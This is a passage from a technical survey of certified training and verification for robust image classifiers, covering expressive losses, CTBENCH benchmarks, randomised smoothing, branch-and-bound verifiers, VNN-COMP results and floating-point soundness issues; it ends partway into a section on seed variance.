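$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \ell(\underline m_\lambda), \qquad \underline m_{\lambda,j} \le m_j(x') \;\text{ for all } x' \in B_{\lambda\epsilon}(x_\lambda),$$

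where $x_\lambda$ is the point of $B_{(1-\lambda)\epsilon}(x)$ closest to $x_{\text{adv}}$. Unless $\lambda = 1$, the SABR loss covers only the small box, so it may be lower than the robust loss. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, SABR also shrinks the interval after each ReLU towards zero, and the loss then need not be an upper bound even for the small box. STAPS combines SABR with TAPS by starting TAPS from SABR's small box.

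### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues call a family of losses $L_\alpha$ expressive if it equals the adversarial loss at $\alpha = 0$ and the certified loss at $\alpha = 1$, stays between the two, and increases continuously with $\alpha$. They prove that SABR meets this definition with $\alpha = \lambda$. They also propose three simpler families that mix the two losses, using IBP for the bounds.

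CC-IBP (convex combination) mixes the margins, MTL-IBP (multi-task learning) mixes the losses, and Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses:

$$L_{\text{CC}} = \ell\big((1-\alpha)\,m(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline m\big),$$

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(m(x_{\text{adv}})) + \alpha\,\ell(\underline m),$$

$$L_{\text{Exp}} = \ell(m(x_{\text{adv}}))^{1-\alpha}\;\ell(\underline m)^{\alpha}.$$

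For the same $\alpha$, the MTL-IBP loss is at least as high as the CC-IBP loss because $\ell$ is convex, and at least as high as the Exp-IBP loss because a weighted arithmetic mean is never below the corresponding geometric mean.

These losses are all at least as large as the adversarial loss, so if the attack finds the worst input, they are upper bounds on the robust loss for every $\alpha$. Otherwise, only $\alpha = 1$ guarantees an upper bound. No one knows during training whether the attack found the worst input, so with $\alpha$ below 1 the loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

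The table shows both situations in the running example, with $\alpha = \lambda = 0.25$. When both weights are 1, the attack finds the worst point, $x = 1$. In the faulty network with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, it stops at $x = -1$ and misses the error at $x = 1$.

| Loss | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (2, 1) | Slope in $w_1$ at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
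| SABR | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| CC-IBP | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

In the faulty network, all the mixed losses are below the robust loss. CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP still have a positive slope in $w_1$, so a gradient step lowers the faulty weight even though the attack missed the problem. SABR's small box runs from −1 to −0.5, where $w_1$ has no effect. The box includes positive inputs only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

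On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased, while certified accuracy under a branch-and-bound verifier could first rise and then fall. At $8/255$ the best compromise was around $\alpha = 0.5$ for all three losses. At $2/255$ it was about 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and close to 0.1 for Exp-IBP.

The best $\alpha$ is not necessarily the one that brings the training loss closest to the robust loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They could not compute the robust loss exactly, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin of 100 validation images to get a tight upper bound. The networks with the lowest sum of this bound and the ordinary loss were often not those whose training loss was closest to the bound. At $2/255$ the better networks came from losses that overestimated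 the robust loss, and at $8/255$ from losses that underestimated it.

De Palma et al. argue that a loss's expressivity matters more than its exact formula. Their main evidence is that CC-IBP, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and SABR all performed similarly once carefully tuned. IBP-R, which trains on adversarial examples and adds a penalty on the size of the relaxation, is a useful test because it is not expressive. In their experiments on TinyImageNet at a radius of $1/255$, it reached 41.1% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy, against 41.3% and 26.5% for CC-IBP. But on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, its best published certified accuracy was 27.6%, about eight points below that of the expressive losses. Expressivity thus seems to matter most at large radii.

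The rest of the training procedure can matter as much as the loss. Fan and Li had earlier used the MTL-IBP loss with $\alpha = 0.5$ as a baseline, training in stages as COLT does. IBP certified their network on 26.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images at $8/255$. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.6% with the same loss and the same $\alpha$. They attribute the improvement to avoiding staged training and using the initialisation and regularisation of Shi and colleagues.

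### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

Differences like this make published results hard to compare. Authors often quote earlier numbers that came from other verifiers, time limits and training schedules, and some tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. CTBENCH implements the main methods in one library, with the same seven-layer network (CNN7), the same verifier and systematic tuning for every method. The training loss always has the form

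$$(1 - w)\,L_{\text{clean}} + w\,L_{\text{robust}} + L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $L_{\text{robust}}$ depends on the method and $L_{\text{reg}}$ contains an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights and the regulariser of Shi and colleagues.

Mao and colleagues also found errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Some implementations computed the ordinary loss with the current batch's statistics but the attack with running averages from earlier batches, so the two parts of the loss were based on slightly different networks. CTBENCH sets the statistics once per batch, from the clean inputs, and uses them throughout.

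The table gives clean and certified accuracy as percentages. For comparison, ordinary training of the same network reached 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | ≈0 | 78.71 | ≈0 | 46.78 | ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 26.77 | 19.82 |
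| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 28.44 | 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 30.58 | 20.96 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 28.64 | 21.58 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 | 30.63 | 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 35.97 | 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 11 points higher than IBP's, and its certified accuracy is 8 points higher. At $8/255$, every certified method except CROWN-IBP has a certified accuracy between 35.1% and 35.5%, so mixing in an attack improves only clean accuracy. CROWN-IBP does better than IBP at the smaller radii but worse at $8/255$, even though its bound is tighter.

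The reported gains over IBP also shrank when CTBENCH compared methods under equal conditions. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the best published certified accuracy was 0.52 points above IBP's, but the best method in CTBENCH led by 0.15 points (93.95% against 93.80%). On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points because IBP gained more from the better training.

The zeros for PGD rest on little evidence. The verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and Mao and colleagues tested no more. De Palma later certified 17.4% of the first 500 TinyImageNet test images for a similar adversarially trained network.

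### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, so De Palma used them as teachers. Let $h(x)$ be the student's activations before its last affine layer, and $h^t(x)$ the teacher's. Ideally, training would lower the largest distance between them over the perturbation set,

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|h(x') - h^t(x)\|_2^2.$$

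This is as intractable as the robust loss, and the same two approximations apply. An attack gives a lower bound, and IBP limits $\underline h$ and $\overline h$ on the student's activations give an upper bound. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, mixes the two with the same $\alpha$ as CC-IBP:

$$\underline h_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline h, \qquad \overline h_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\overline h,$$

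$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}} = L_{\text{CC}} + \beta \sum_i \max\big\{(\underline h_{\alpha,i} - h^t_i(x))^2,\; (\overline h_{\alpha,i} - h^t_i(x))^2\big\}.$$

The maximum is taken over both ends of each interval because the point farthest from a given number is always an endpoint. Applying the IBP rule to the last layer, with these mixed intervals as input, also gives the mixed margins of CC-IBP. In the main experiments, the coefficient $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of CROWN-IBP) was 5 divided by the number of activations. The extra term is never negative, so the CC-Dist loss is at least as large as the CC-IBP loss, but it still isn't guaranteed to exceed the robust loss.

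The table shows averages over six training runs. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Data set and $\epsilon$ | CC-IBP: clean | Certified | CC-Dist: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

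Of these gains, only the one in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ has overlapping confidence intervals. Similar terms for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R raised clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ and on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, they made no clear difference for SABR or MTL-IBP, and De Palma did not test IBP-R in that setting.

Teachers with ordinary training produced worse students than robust teachers did. At $2/255$ on CIFAR-10, increasing the weight $\beta$ of the teacher term kept raising both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but certified accuracy peaked at an intermediate $\beta$ and then fell. When $\beta$ is very large, the student presumably copies too much of a teacher that is itself hard to verify.

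### What certified losses do for robustness under attack

In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested whether a certified loss can improve robustness against actual attacks. Researchers usually assume that certified training sacrifices this robustness in exchange for proofs.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes an adversarial example in one step, by changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Training on such examples takes little compute, but the network can become robust to this one attack while its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In tests on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, this happened about halfway through training at $\epsilon = 8/255$ and by the third of 30 epochs at $\epsilon = 24/255$. Adding MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented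 it at both radii.

A cheaper penalty, which they call ForwAbs, also worked. It passes the width of the input intervals through the absolute values of the weights and skips the activations:

$$\bar\delta^1 = 2\epsilon\,|W^{(1)}|\mathbf 1, \qquad \bar\delta^k = |W^{(k)}|\,\bar\delta^{k-1}, \qquad L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathbf 1^\top \bar\delta^n.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $n$ is the number of affine layers. Because ReLU never widens an interval, $\bar\delta^n$ is at least the width of the IBP output interval. In the running example with both weights equal to 1, $\bar\delta^n$ is 4, while the IBP width is 2. If the output is a single margin, $\lambda = 1$ makes the loss an upper bound on the robust loss, because the worst-case margin cannot be more than $\bar\delta^n$ below the margin at $x_{\text{adv}}$. A smaller $\lambda$ does not guarantee this bound but still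 penalises wide intervals.

The deep network also showed a difference between MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP. Its IBP loss before training was more than $10^{10}$ times that of CNN7. In MTL-IBP, the IBP term then either dominates the loss or, with a tiny $\alpha$, has almost no effect once the bounds become small. Exp-IBP depends on relative changes instead:

$$\nabla L_{\text{Exp}} = L_{\text{Exp}}\Big[(1-\alpha)\frac{\nabla L_{\text{adv}}}{L_{\text{adv}}} + \alpha\frac{\nabla L_{\text{cert}}}{L_{\text{cert}}}\Big],$$

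where $L_{\text{cert}}$ is the certified loss $\ell(\underline m)$. When they tuned both losses for IBP certificates at $8/255$, Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy on this network, while MTL-IBP reached almost none.

The comparison with stronger attacks uses CNN7 trained for 160 epochs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, averaged over five runs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with 5 and 10 attack steps. N-FGSM is FGSM with added noise, and Exp-IBP and ForwAbs use it as their attack in this comparison.

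| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| PGD-5 | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD-10 | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 | 4.31 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 3.25 |
| IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |

Pure IBP training, which uses no attack, had the highest average on CIFAR-10 at $16/255$ and $24/255$. Its lead over PGD-10 was within the confidence intervals at $16/255$. The lead was clear at $24/255$, but accuracy was only 16.73%, compared with 10% for a classifier that always returns the same class. At $8/255$, IBP was almost 11 points behind PGD-10, which was also the best on CIFAR-100. De Palma and colleagues add that tuning for robustness under attack lowered clean accuracy considerably.

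The choice of baseline affects such comparisons. In CTBENCH, SABR and MTL-IBP were slightly more accurate under attack than PGD training on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ (36.1% and 36.0% against 35.9%), while the other certified methods were less accurate, some only slightly. But that PGD network is weaker than the PGD-10 network in the table, and EDAC, a newer adversarial training method in CTBENCH, reached 42.5%.

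### Training for randomised smoothing

For a smoothed classifier with two classes, the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the base classifier returns the correct class under noise. Training for smoothing therefore has to raise $p$. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops sharply if the base classifier was trained only on clean images.

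The simplest remedy is noise augmentation, which trains the base classifier on noisy copies of each image. If $F_y(z)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class at input $z$, the loss is

$$\bar L = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[-\log F_y(x + \eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

No bound appears in this loss, but it still controls the certified radius. If the network misclassifies a noisy copy, then $F_y$ is at most ½ there and the loss on that copy is at least $\log 2$. The probability of a misclassification is therefore at most $\bar L/\log 2$, which gives

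$$p \ge 1 - \frac{\bar L}{\log 2}, \qquad R \ge \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(1 - \frac{\bar L}{\log 2}\Big),$$

where the limit on $R$ is positive if $\bar L$ is below $\tfrac12 \log 2 \approx 0.35$. In the running example with $\sigma = 0.5$, $\bar L$ is about 0.30, so $p$ is at least 0.57 and the radius at least 0.09. The actual certified radius is 1.39. The limit is loose, but this does no harm because the certification procedure estimates $p$ directly.

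SmoothAdv, which Salman et al. proposed in 2019, applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. Its objective is the worst loss of the averaged probabilities,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} -\log \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[F_y(x + \delta + \eta)\big].$$

The attack estimates the average from a few noise samples and may miss the worst $\delta$, so the training loss is not an upper bound. The exact maximum is taken over a set that includes $\delta = 0$, so lowering this maximum also raises the average probability of the correct class at $x$ itself.

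MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, trains the network to increase the radius directly, without using an attack. The share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly is a step function of the weights, so MACER replaces it with the average of the network's output probabilities, which is differentiable. It then puts these averages into the radius formula to estimate the radius. For correctly classified examples, MACER adds a penalty to the classification loss if this estimate is below a chosen target. The estimate comes from a small number of noise samples, so it is not a certificate.

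Li and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using the same network design (ResNet-110) and certification procedure on 500 test images. The columns show certified accuracy at four Euclidean radii. Adversarial training here means SmoothAdv.

| Training of the base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 61.2% | 43.2% | 22.4% | 14.0% |
| MACER | 68.8% | 52.6% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
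| Adversarial training | 73.0% | 57.8% | 37.2% | 28.2% |
| Adversarial training and pretraining | 81.8% | 62.6% | 37.2% | 30.2% |

Adversarial training doubles certified accuracy at radius 1.5. For a fixed noise level, this gain must come from higher values of $p$ on the test images. The extra pretraining helps mainly at small radii. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, with a different network, adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 52.0% to 65.0% at $2/255$ and from 12.8% to 25.4% at $8/255$. The 65.0% is close to the best CTBENCH result at $2/255$, while the 25.4% is about ten points below the best at $8/255$. Both figures rely on probabilistic certificates.

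Instead of training the classifier on noisy images, one can train a separate denoiser $D$ to recover the clean image, for example by minimising $\mathbb{E}\|D(x + \eta) - x\|^2$. The base classifier is then $f(D(\cdot))$, where $f$ can be an existing classifier. The smoothing certificate treats this combination as a black box, so its proof applies unchanged. The reconstruction loss does not contain $p$, but if $D$ recovers the image well, $f$ classifies most noisy copies correctly and $p$ is high. Li and colleagues report competitive results with diffusion models, large image generators that learn to remove noise, but each of the many noisy copies then has to pass through a very large network.

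Lin and colleagues try to avoid both noise training and the many noisy copies. They approximate the first layers of the network by a linear function around $x$, calculate how the noise would spread through it, and draw samples from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. A lower confidence limit computed from these samples replaces the usual limit on $p$ in the radius formula. They claim that the certificates are valid, but the confidence limit covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, so the stated radius can be too large if the linear approximation overestimates $p$.

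## Training with one verifier and checking with another

A falling certified loss can mean that the network has become more robust, or only that one verifier's bound has become tighter. We can tell these apart by attacking the trained network and checking it with other verifiers.

De Palma's adversarially trained teacher withstood attacks on most images at $2/255$, but branch and bound certified almost none, which shows how far a network's robustness can exceed what a verifier can prove. The running example with both weights equal to 1 has the same problem on a small scale. It is robust at input 0, and CROWN certifies it there, but IBP does not.

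A looser verifier can also certify a network that a tighter one cannot. For the margin $0.5 + z$, where $z$ is the output of a ReLU unit whose input lies between −0.5 and 1, CROWN's lower line gives a bound of 0, while IBP uses $z \ge 0$ and gets the exact worst case, 0.5. Both networks are robust, but each verifier certifies only one of them.

### Seventeen verifiers on fourteen networks

Li and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch on CIFAR-10. They trained seven architectures, with between 50 and about 200,000 neurons, at $\epsilon = 8/255$, once adversarially with PGD and once with CROWN-IBP. They then ran 17 deterministic verifiers on 100 test images for up to 60 seconds per image, and counted a timeout as a failure. The table gives some results for the smallest network, the largest one and a convolutional network in between. All figures are percentages of images.

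| | Smallest, PGD | Smallest, CROWN-IBP | Middle, PGD | Middle, CROWN-IBP | Largest, PGD | Largest, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean images | 33 | 31 | 53 | 48 | 66 | 46 |
| Correct under PGD attack | 22 | 28 | 33 | 39 | 41 | 31 |
| Certified by mixed-integer solver | 19 | 27 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified by IBP | 0 | 27 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 28 |
| Certified by CROWN-IBP | 9 | 27 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 25 |
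| Certified by CROWN | 15 | 27 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified by Wong–Kolter dual | 15 | 25 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Certified by product of layer Lipschitz constants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the largest network, adversarial training gave higher accuracy under attack than CROWN-IBP training, but none of the 17 verifiers certified a single image. After CROWN-IBP training, IBP certified 28% of the images, close to the 31% that withstood the attack, which is the most any verifier could certify. The verifiers failed on the adversarially trained network for different reasons. The mixed-integer solver is complete, so it can fail to certify a robust image only by running out of time. The Lipschitz product takes almost no time to compute, so its failures come from a loose bound.

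The middle network shows a mismatch even among linear relaxations. After CROWN-IBP training, IBP certified 35% of the images, CROWN 20% and the Wong–Kolter dual 15%, although IBP is by far the loosest of the three on ordinary networks. Some of the difference may come from the time limit, but CROWN's bound can also be looser than IBP's, as in the one-unit example above.

These figures also help show whether certified training makes networks more robust or only easier to verify. For five of the seven architectures, the share of images certified after CROWN-IBP training exceeds the share on which the PGD-trained network withstood the attack. On the middle network, the shares are 36% and 33%. The certified share is a lower limit on the CROWN-IBP network's robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the PGD-trained network's, so in these five cases the CROWN-IBP network is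 more robust on the images tested. The leads are only 2 to 11 images out of 100, though, and the largest network is an exception. The robust accuracy of its PGD-trained version lies somewhere between 0% and 41%, so it is unclear which version is more robust.

The survey's leaderboard ends in August 2022, and the 17 verifiers in the comparison do not include α,β-CROWN, which has led the field since 2021. But De Palma's 2026 teacher network shows that stronger verifiers have not removed the mismatch.

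### What each verifier needs

A verifier $v$ certifies an input when the worst-case margin $m^*$ is larger than the verifier's relaxation gap $g_v$. The margin is the same for every verifier, but their gaps depend on different features of the weights. Training on one verifier's bound raises $m^* - g_v$ for that verifier but doesn't necessarily shrink the gap of any other.

Li and colleagues explain their results by the properties each certification method needs. IBP needs narrow intervals and few paths that cancel each other. The other linear relaxations need few unstable units, with narrow input ranges. A Lipschitz certificate needs a small Lipschitz constant that can be computed in practice, and randomised smoothing needs a base classifier that is correct on most noisy copies of an input. Neither ordinary nor adversarial training directly rewards any of these properties.

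For smoothing, they give an argument but no measurements. A network trained on noisy images can have many unstable units, which make relaxations of it loose. A network trained with a linear relaxation at $8/255$ has been trained only for changes of up to eight brightness steps per pixel. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a standard deviation of 64 steps, and the relaxation's loss does not prepare the network for noise that large.

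Complete verifiers are less selective because they can close any gap given enough time. Li and colleagues found that, on small and medium networks, adversarially trained defences rank in the same order by certified accuracy as by accuracy under strong attacks, which suggests that the robustness seen under attack is real. However, complete verification can be slow, and the time it takes also depends on how the network was trained.

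### Branch and bound

Most leading complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin and an attack to compute an upper bound. If the lower bound is positive, the input is robust. If the upper bound is negative, the attack has found a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable unit and creates two subproblems, one with $\hat z \ge 0$ and $z = \hat z$, and the other with $\hat z \le 0$ and $z = 0$.

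The chosen unit is now affine in both subproblems, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The verifier bounds each subproblem again, discards those that have a positive lower bound or that no input can satisfy, and splits the rest. When none remain, the input is certified. The search must end because a subproblem with no unstable units left is a linear program, which is easy to solve exactly.

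In the two-input example, the margin is $2.5 - a_1 - a_2$, where $a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, $a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and both inputs are between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the minimum margin, and the point $(1, 0)$ gives an upper bound of 0.5. Because zero lies between these bounds, the verifier has to split.

| Subproblem | Largest $a_1 + a_2$ in the relaxation | Lower bound | Next step |
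|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | −0.5 | split unit 1 |
| Unit 1 inactive | 2 | 0.5 | discard |
| Unit 1 active | 3 | −0.5 | split unit 2 |
| Unit 1 active, unit 2 inactive | 2 | 0.5 | discard |
| Both units active | 2 | 0.5 | discard |

The proof takes two splits and five bounds. In the third row, the first split has not helped, because the relaxation still allows $a_2 = 1$ at the corner $(1, 1)$, where its true value is 0.

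A tighter relaxation can prevent such splits. On the whole square, the multi-neuron relaxation gives a bound of 0.5 and the semidefinite one gives 0.09, so with either one the search would end at the first row. Changing the weights can also prevent splits. If both output weights fall from 1 to 0.8, the triangle bound becomes $2.5 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0.1$, and no split is needed. With $n$ unstable units the search can reach $2^n$ final subproblems, so each subproblem that the verifier discards early can save an exponential amount of work.

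Mixed-integer solvers conduct a similar search. They give each unstable unit, with input limits $l < 0 < u$, a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1, and add

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \hat z - l(1 - s), \qquad z \le u s.$$

Setting $s = 1$ makes the unit active and $s = 0$ makes it inactive. To get a bound, the solver lets $s$ take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on $z$ then allow the largest $z$ where they are equal, at $s = (\hat z - l)/(u - l)$, which gives $z \le \frac{u}{u-l}(\hat z - l)$. This is the chord of the triangle, so the solver starts from the same relaxation as the linear program.

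Li and colleagues estimate that branch and bound can verify networks with up to about 100,000 neurons within minutes if the networks were trained for certification. They put the limit at about 10,000 neurons and six layers for networks without such training. On their middle network, with the same time limit, the mixed-integer solver certified 36% of images after CROWN-IBP training and none after PGD training. The mixed losses of the previous section depend on training making verification easier, because branch and bound has to close the gap they leave.

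### Training for fewer splits

In 2018 Xiao and colleagues trained networks specifically for exact verification. They identified two properties that shorten it, sparse weights and stable ReLU units. For sparsity they used an $\ell_1$ penalty and removed small weights. For stability they added a loss for each unit,

$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l),$$

which is low when $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, so that the unit is stable, and high when zero lies well inside the interval. Adding this loss to adversarial training reduced the number of unstable units and made mixed-integer verification considerably faster.

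Training and search are linked in the same way when there is no adversary. Engineers often train a network, called a surrogate model, to imitate a slow or complicated function, then search for the input that minimises the network's output. This search is the same mixed-integer problem as verification, except that the output replaces the margin and the whole input range replaces the perturbation set. Calvin Tsay studied how to train surrogates that can be optimised quickly in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, published in April 2026.

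He tested several penalties. One is the average width $u - l$ of the IBP intervals. Another is the average of $\min(-l, u)$ over the unstable units, which measures how far each unit is from being stable. A third is the relaxation gap at a training input $x$,

$$\delta(x) = f(x) - V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the smallest output that the linear relaxation allows at that input. Computing $V$ takes a linear program at each training step, but its gradient is then almost free. If $\nu_j$ is the dual multiplier of unit $j$'s affine equation and $\tilde z_k$ is the relaxed output of unit $k$ in the layer before, then

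$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial b_j} = \nu_j, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial W_{jk}} = \nu_j\,\tilde z_k,$$

with the limits $l$ and $u$ held fixed. The multipliers that prove the bound thus also show how to change the weights.

The table shows results for networks with five hidden layers of 25 units, trained to imitate the Ackley function, a bumpy test function of two variables. Every penalty has a coefficient of $10^{-4}$. The last column gives the test error relative to training without a penalty, averaged over three test functions. A node is one subproblem in the search, which had a limit of 30 minutes.

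| Penalty | Unstable units (of 125) | Relaxation gap | Nodes | Seconds | Relative test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.0 | 778 | over 2,558,000 | over 1,800 | 1.00 |
| Xiao's stability loss | 124.5 | 741 | over 2,145,000 | over 1,800 | 1.01 |
| Distance from stability | 101.2 | 12.7 | 357,570 | 492 | 0.80 |
| Interval width | 99.3 | 8.5 | 486,829 | 470 | 0.78 |
| Relaxation gap | 125.0 | 0.02 | 601,896 | 592 | 0.90 |
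| Interval width and relaxation gap | 99.8 | 0.00 | 2,772 | 2.5 | 0.89 |

Penalising the gap alone nearly closed it but left every unit unstable, and the solver still needed 600,000 nodes. Adding the width penalty cut the node count by a factor of more than 200. A tight relaxation and few unstable units therefore both matter for this type of problem. The gap may matter more in verification because, as Tsay points out, a verifier can often stop once it finds any positive lower bound, without finding the exact worst case.

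The error did not rise at this coefficient but did at larger ones. With the combined penalty at $10^{-2}$, the error was 43 times the unpenalised network's. The combined penalty also made training about ten times slower because of the linear programs, while the width penalty alone made it about 2.5 times slower.

Xiao's loss had almost no effect here, and its formula suggests a reason. The slope of the loss in $u$ is $-l\,(1 - \tanh^2(1 + u\,l))$. This slope is 1 for limits of −1 and 1 but only about a millionth for −3 and 3, so the loss barely pushes units with wide limits towards stability. Surrogates have wide limits because they must cover the whole input range. Robustness verification uses small perturbation sets, which give narrower limits, so Tsay's result does not contradict the speed-ups that Xiao's group found.

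### The verification competition

The best public comparison of verifiers is the annual VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal price, with networks and properties in standard formats. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. That year's competition had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 in an extended track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of the newcomer Vibecheck and PyRAT, with NeuralSAT fourth.

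α,β-CROWN is branch and bound with CROWN bounds in place of linear programs, which lets a graphics processor bound many subproblems at once. It chooses the slopes $\alpha$ of the lower lines by gradient ascent instead of by the smallest-area rule, so it can find the bound of 0.5 that plain CROWN misses in the one-unit example. The $\beta$ are multipliers for the splits. In a subproblem with $\hat z \ge 0$, the expression $m - \beta \hat z$ never exceeds $m$ when $\beta \ge 0$, so its minimum is a valid lower bound, and some $\beta$ may make that bound tighter. As with other dual bounds, the verifier can stop the ascent at any time.

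The 2026 benchmarks range from the small networks for aircraft collision avoidance that Katz and colleagues verified to classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the 16-layer image network VGG-16 and vision transformers. α,β-CROWN entered all of them. A tool's rank does not show how many problems it can solve, because the organisers scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points, even if it solved only a few instances. Extra time seems to help little. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, note that in the 2025 results α,β-CROWN found nearly all its answers within five minutes.

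### Proofs that are wrong

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. A false proof therefore earns points unless another tool finds an input that refutes it.

Rounding makes even this check difficult. Most verification methods reason about real numbers, while networks run in floating-point arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, $16{,}777{,}216 + 1$ gives $16{,}777{,}216$. If a network computes its margin by adding 1 to $16{,}777{,}216$, subtracting $16{,}777{,}216$ and then subtracting 0.5, the margin is 0.5 in real arithmetic but −0.5 on the computer. A correct proof that the margin is positive in real arithmetic would then be false for the network as it runs. Li and colleagues report that an adversary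 can exploit such errors to fool complete verifiers, as shown by Zombori and colleagues and by Jia and Rinard.

Errors of this kind also occur in current tools. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark by Manino and colleagues that targets floating-point problems, where 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. They also cite VNN-COMP 2025's finding that the same verification can give different results on different hardware. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds account for rounding. The developers of ACT, another entrant, compare its bounds with sampled runs of the network. This can reveal an unsound bound but cannot prove that a bound is sound.

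Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the input limits by a small tolerance. This enlarged the perturbation set, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved the original property and the other refuted the relaxed one. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise another tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on how the reference software rounds.

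### Differences between random seeds

Even with a sound verifier, the number of certificates can depend on chance. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of 100 test images.

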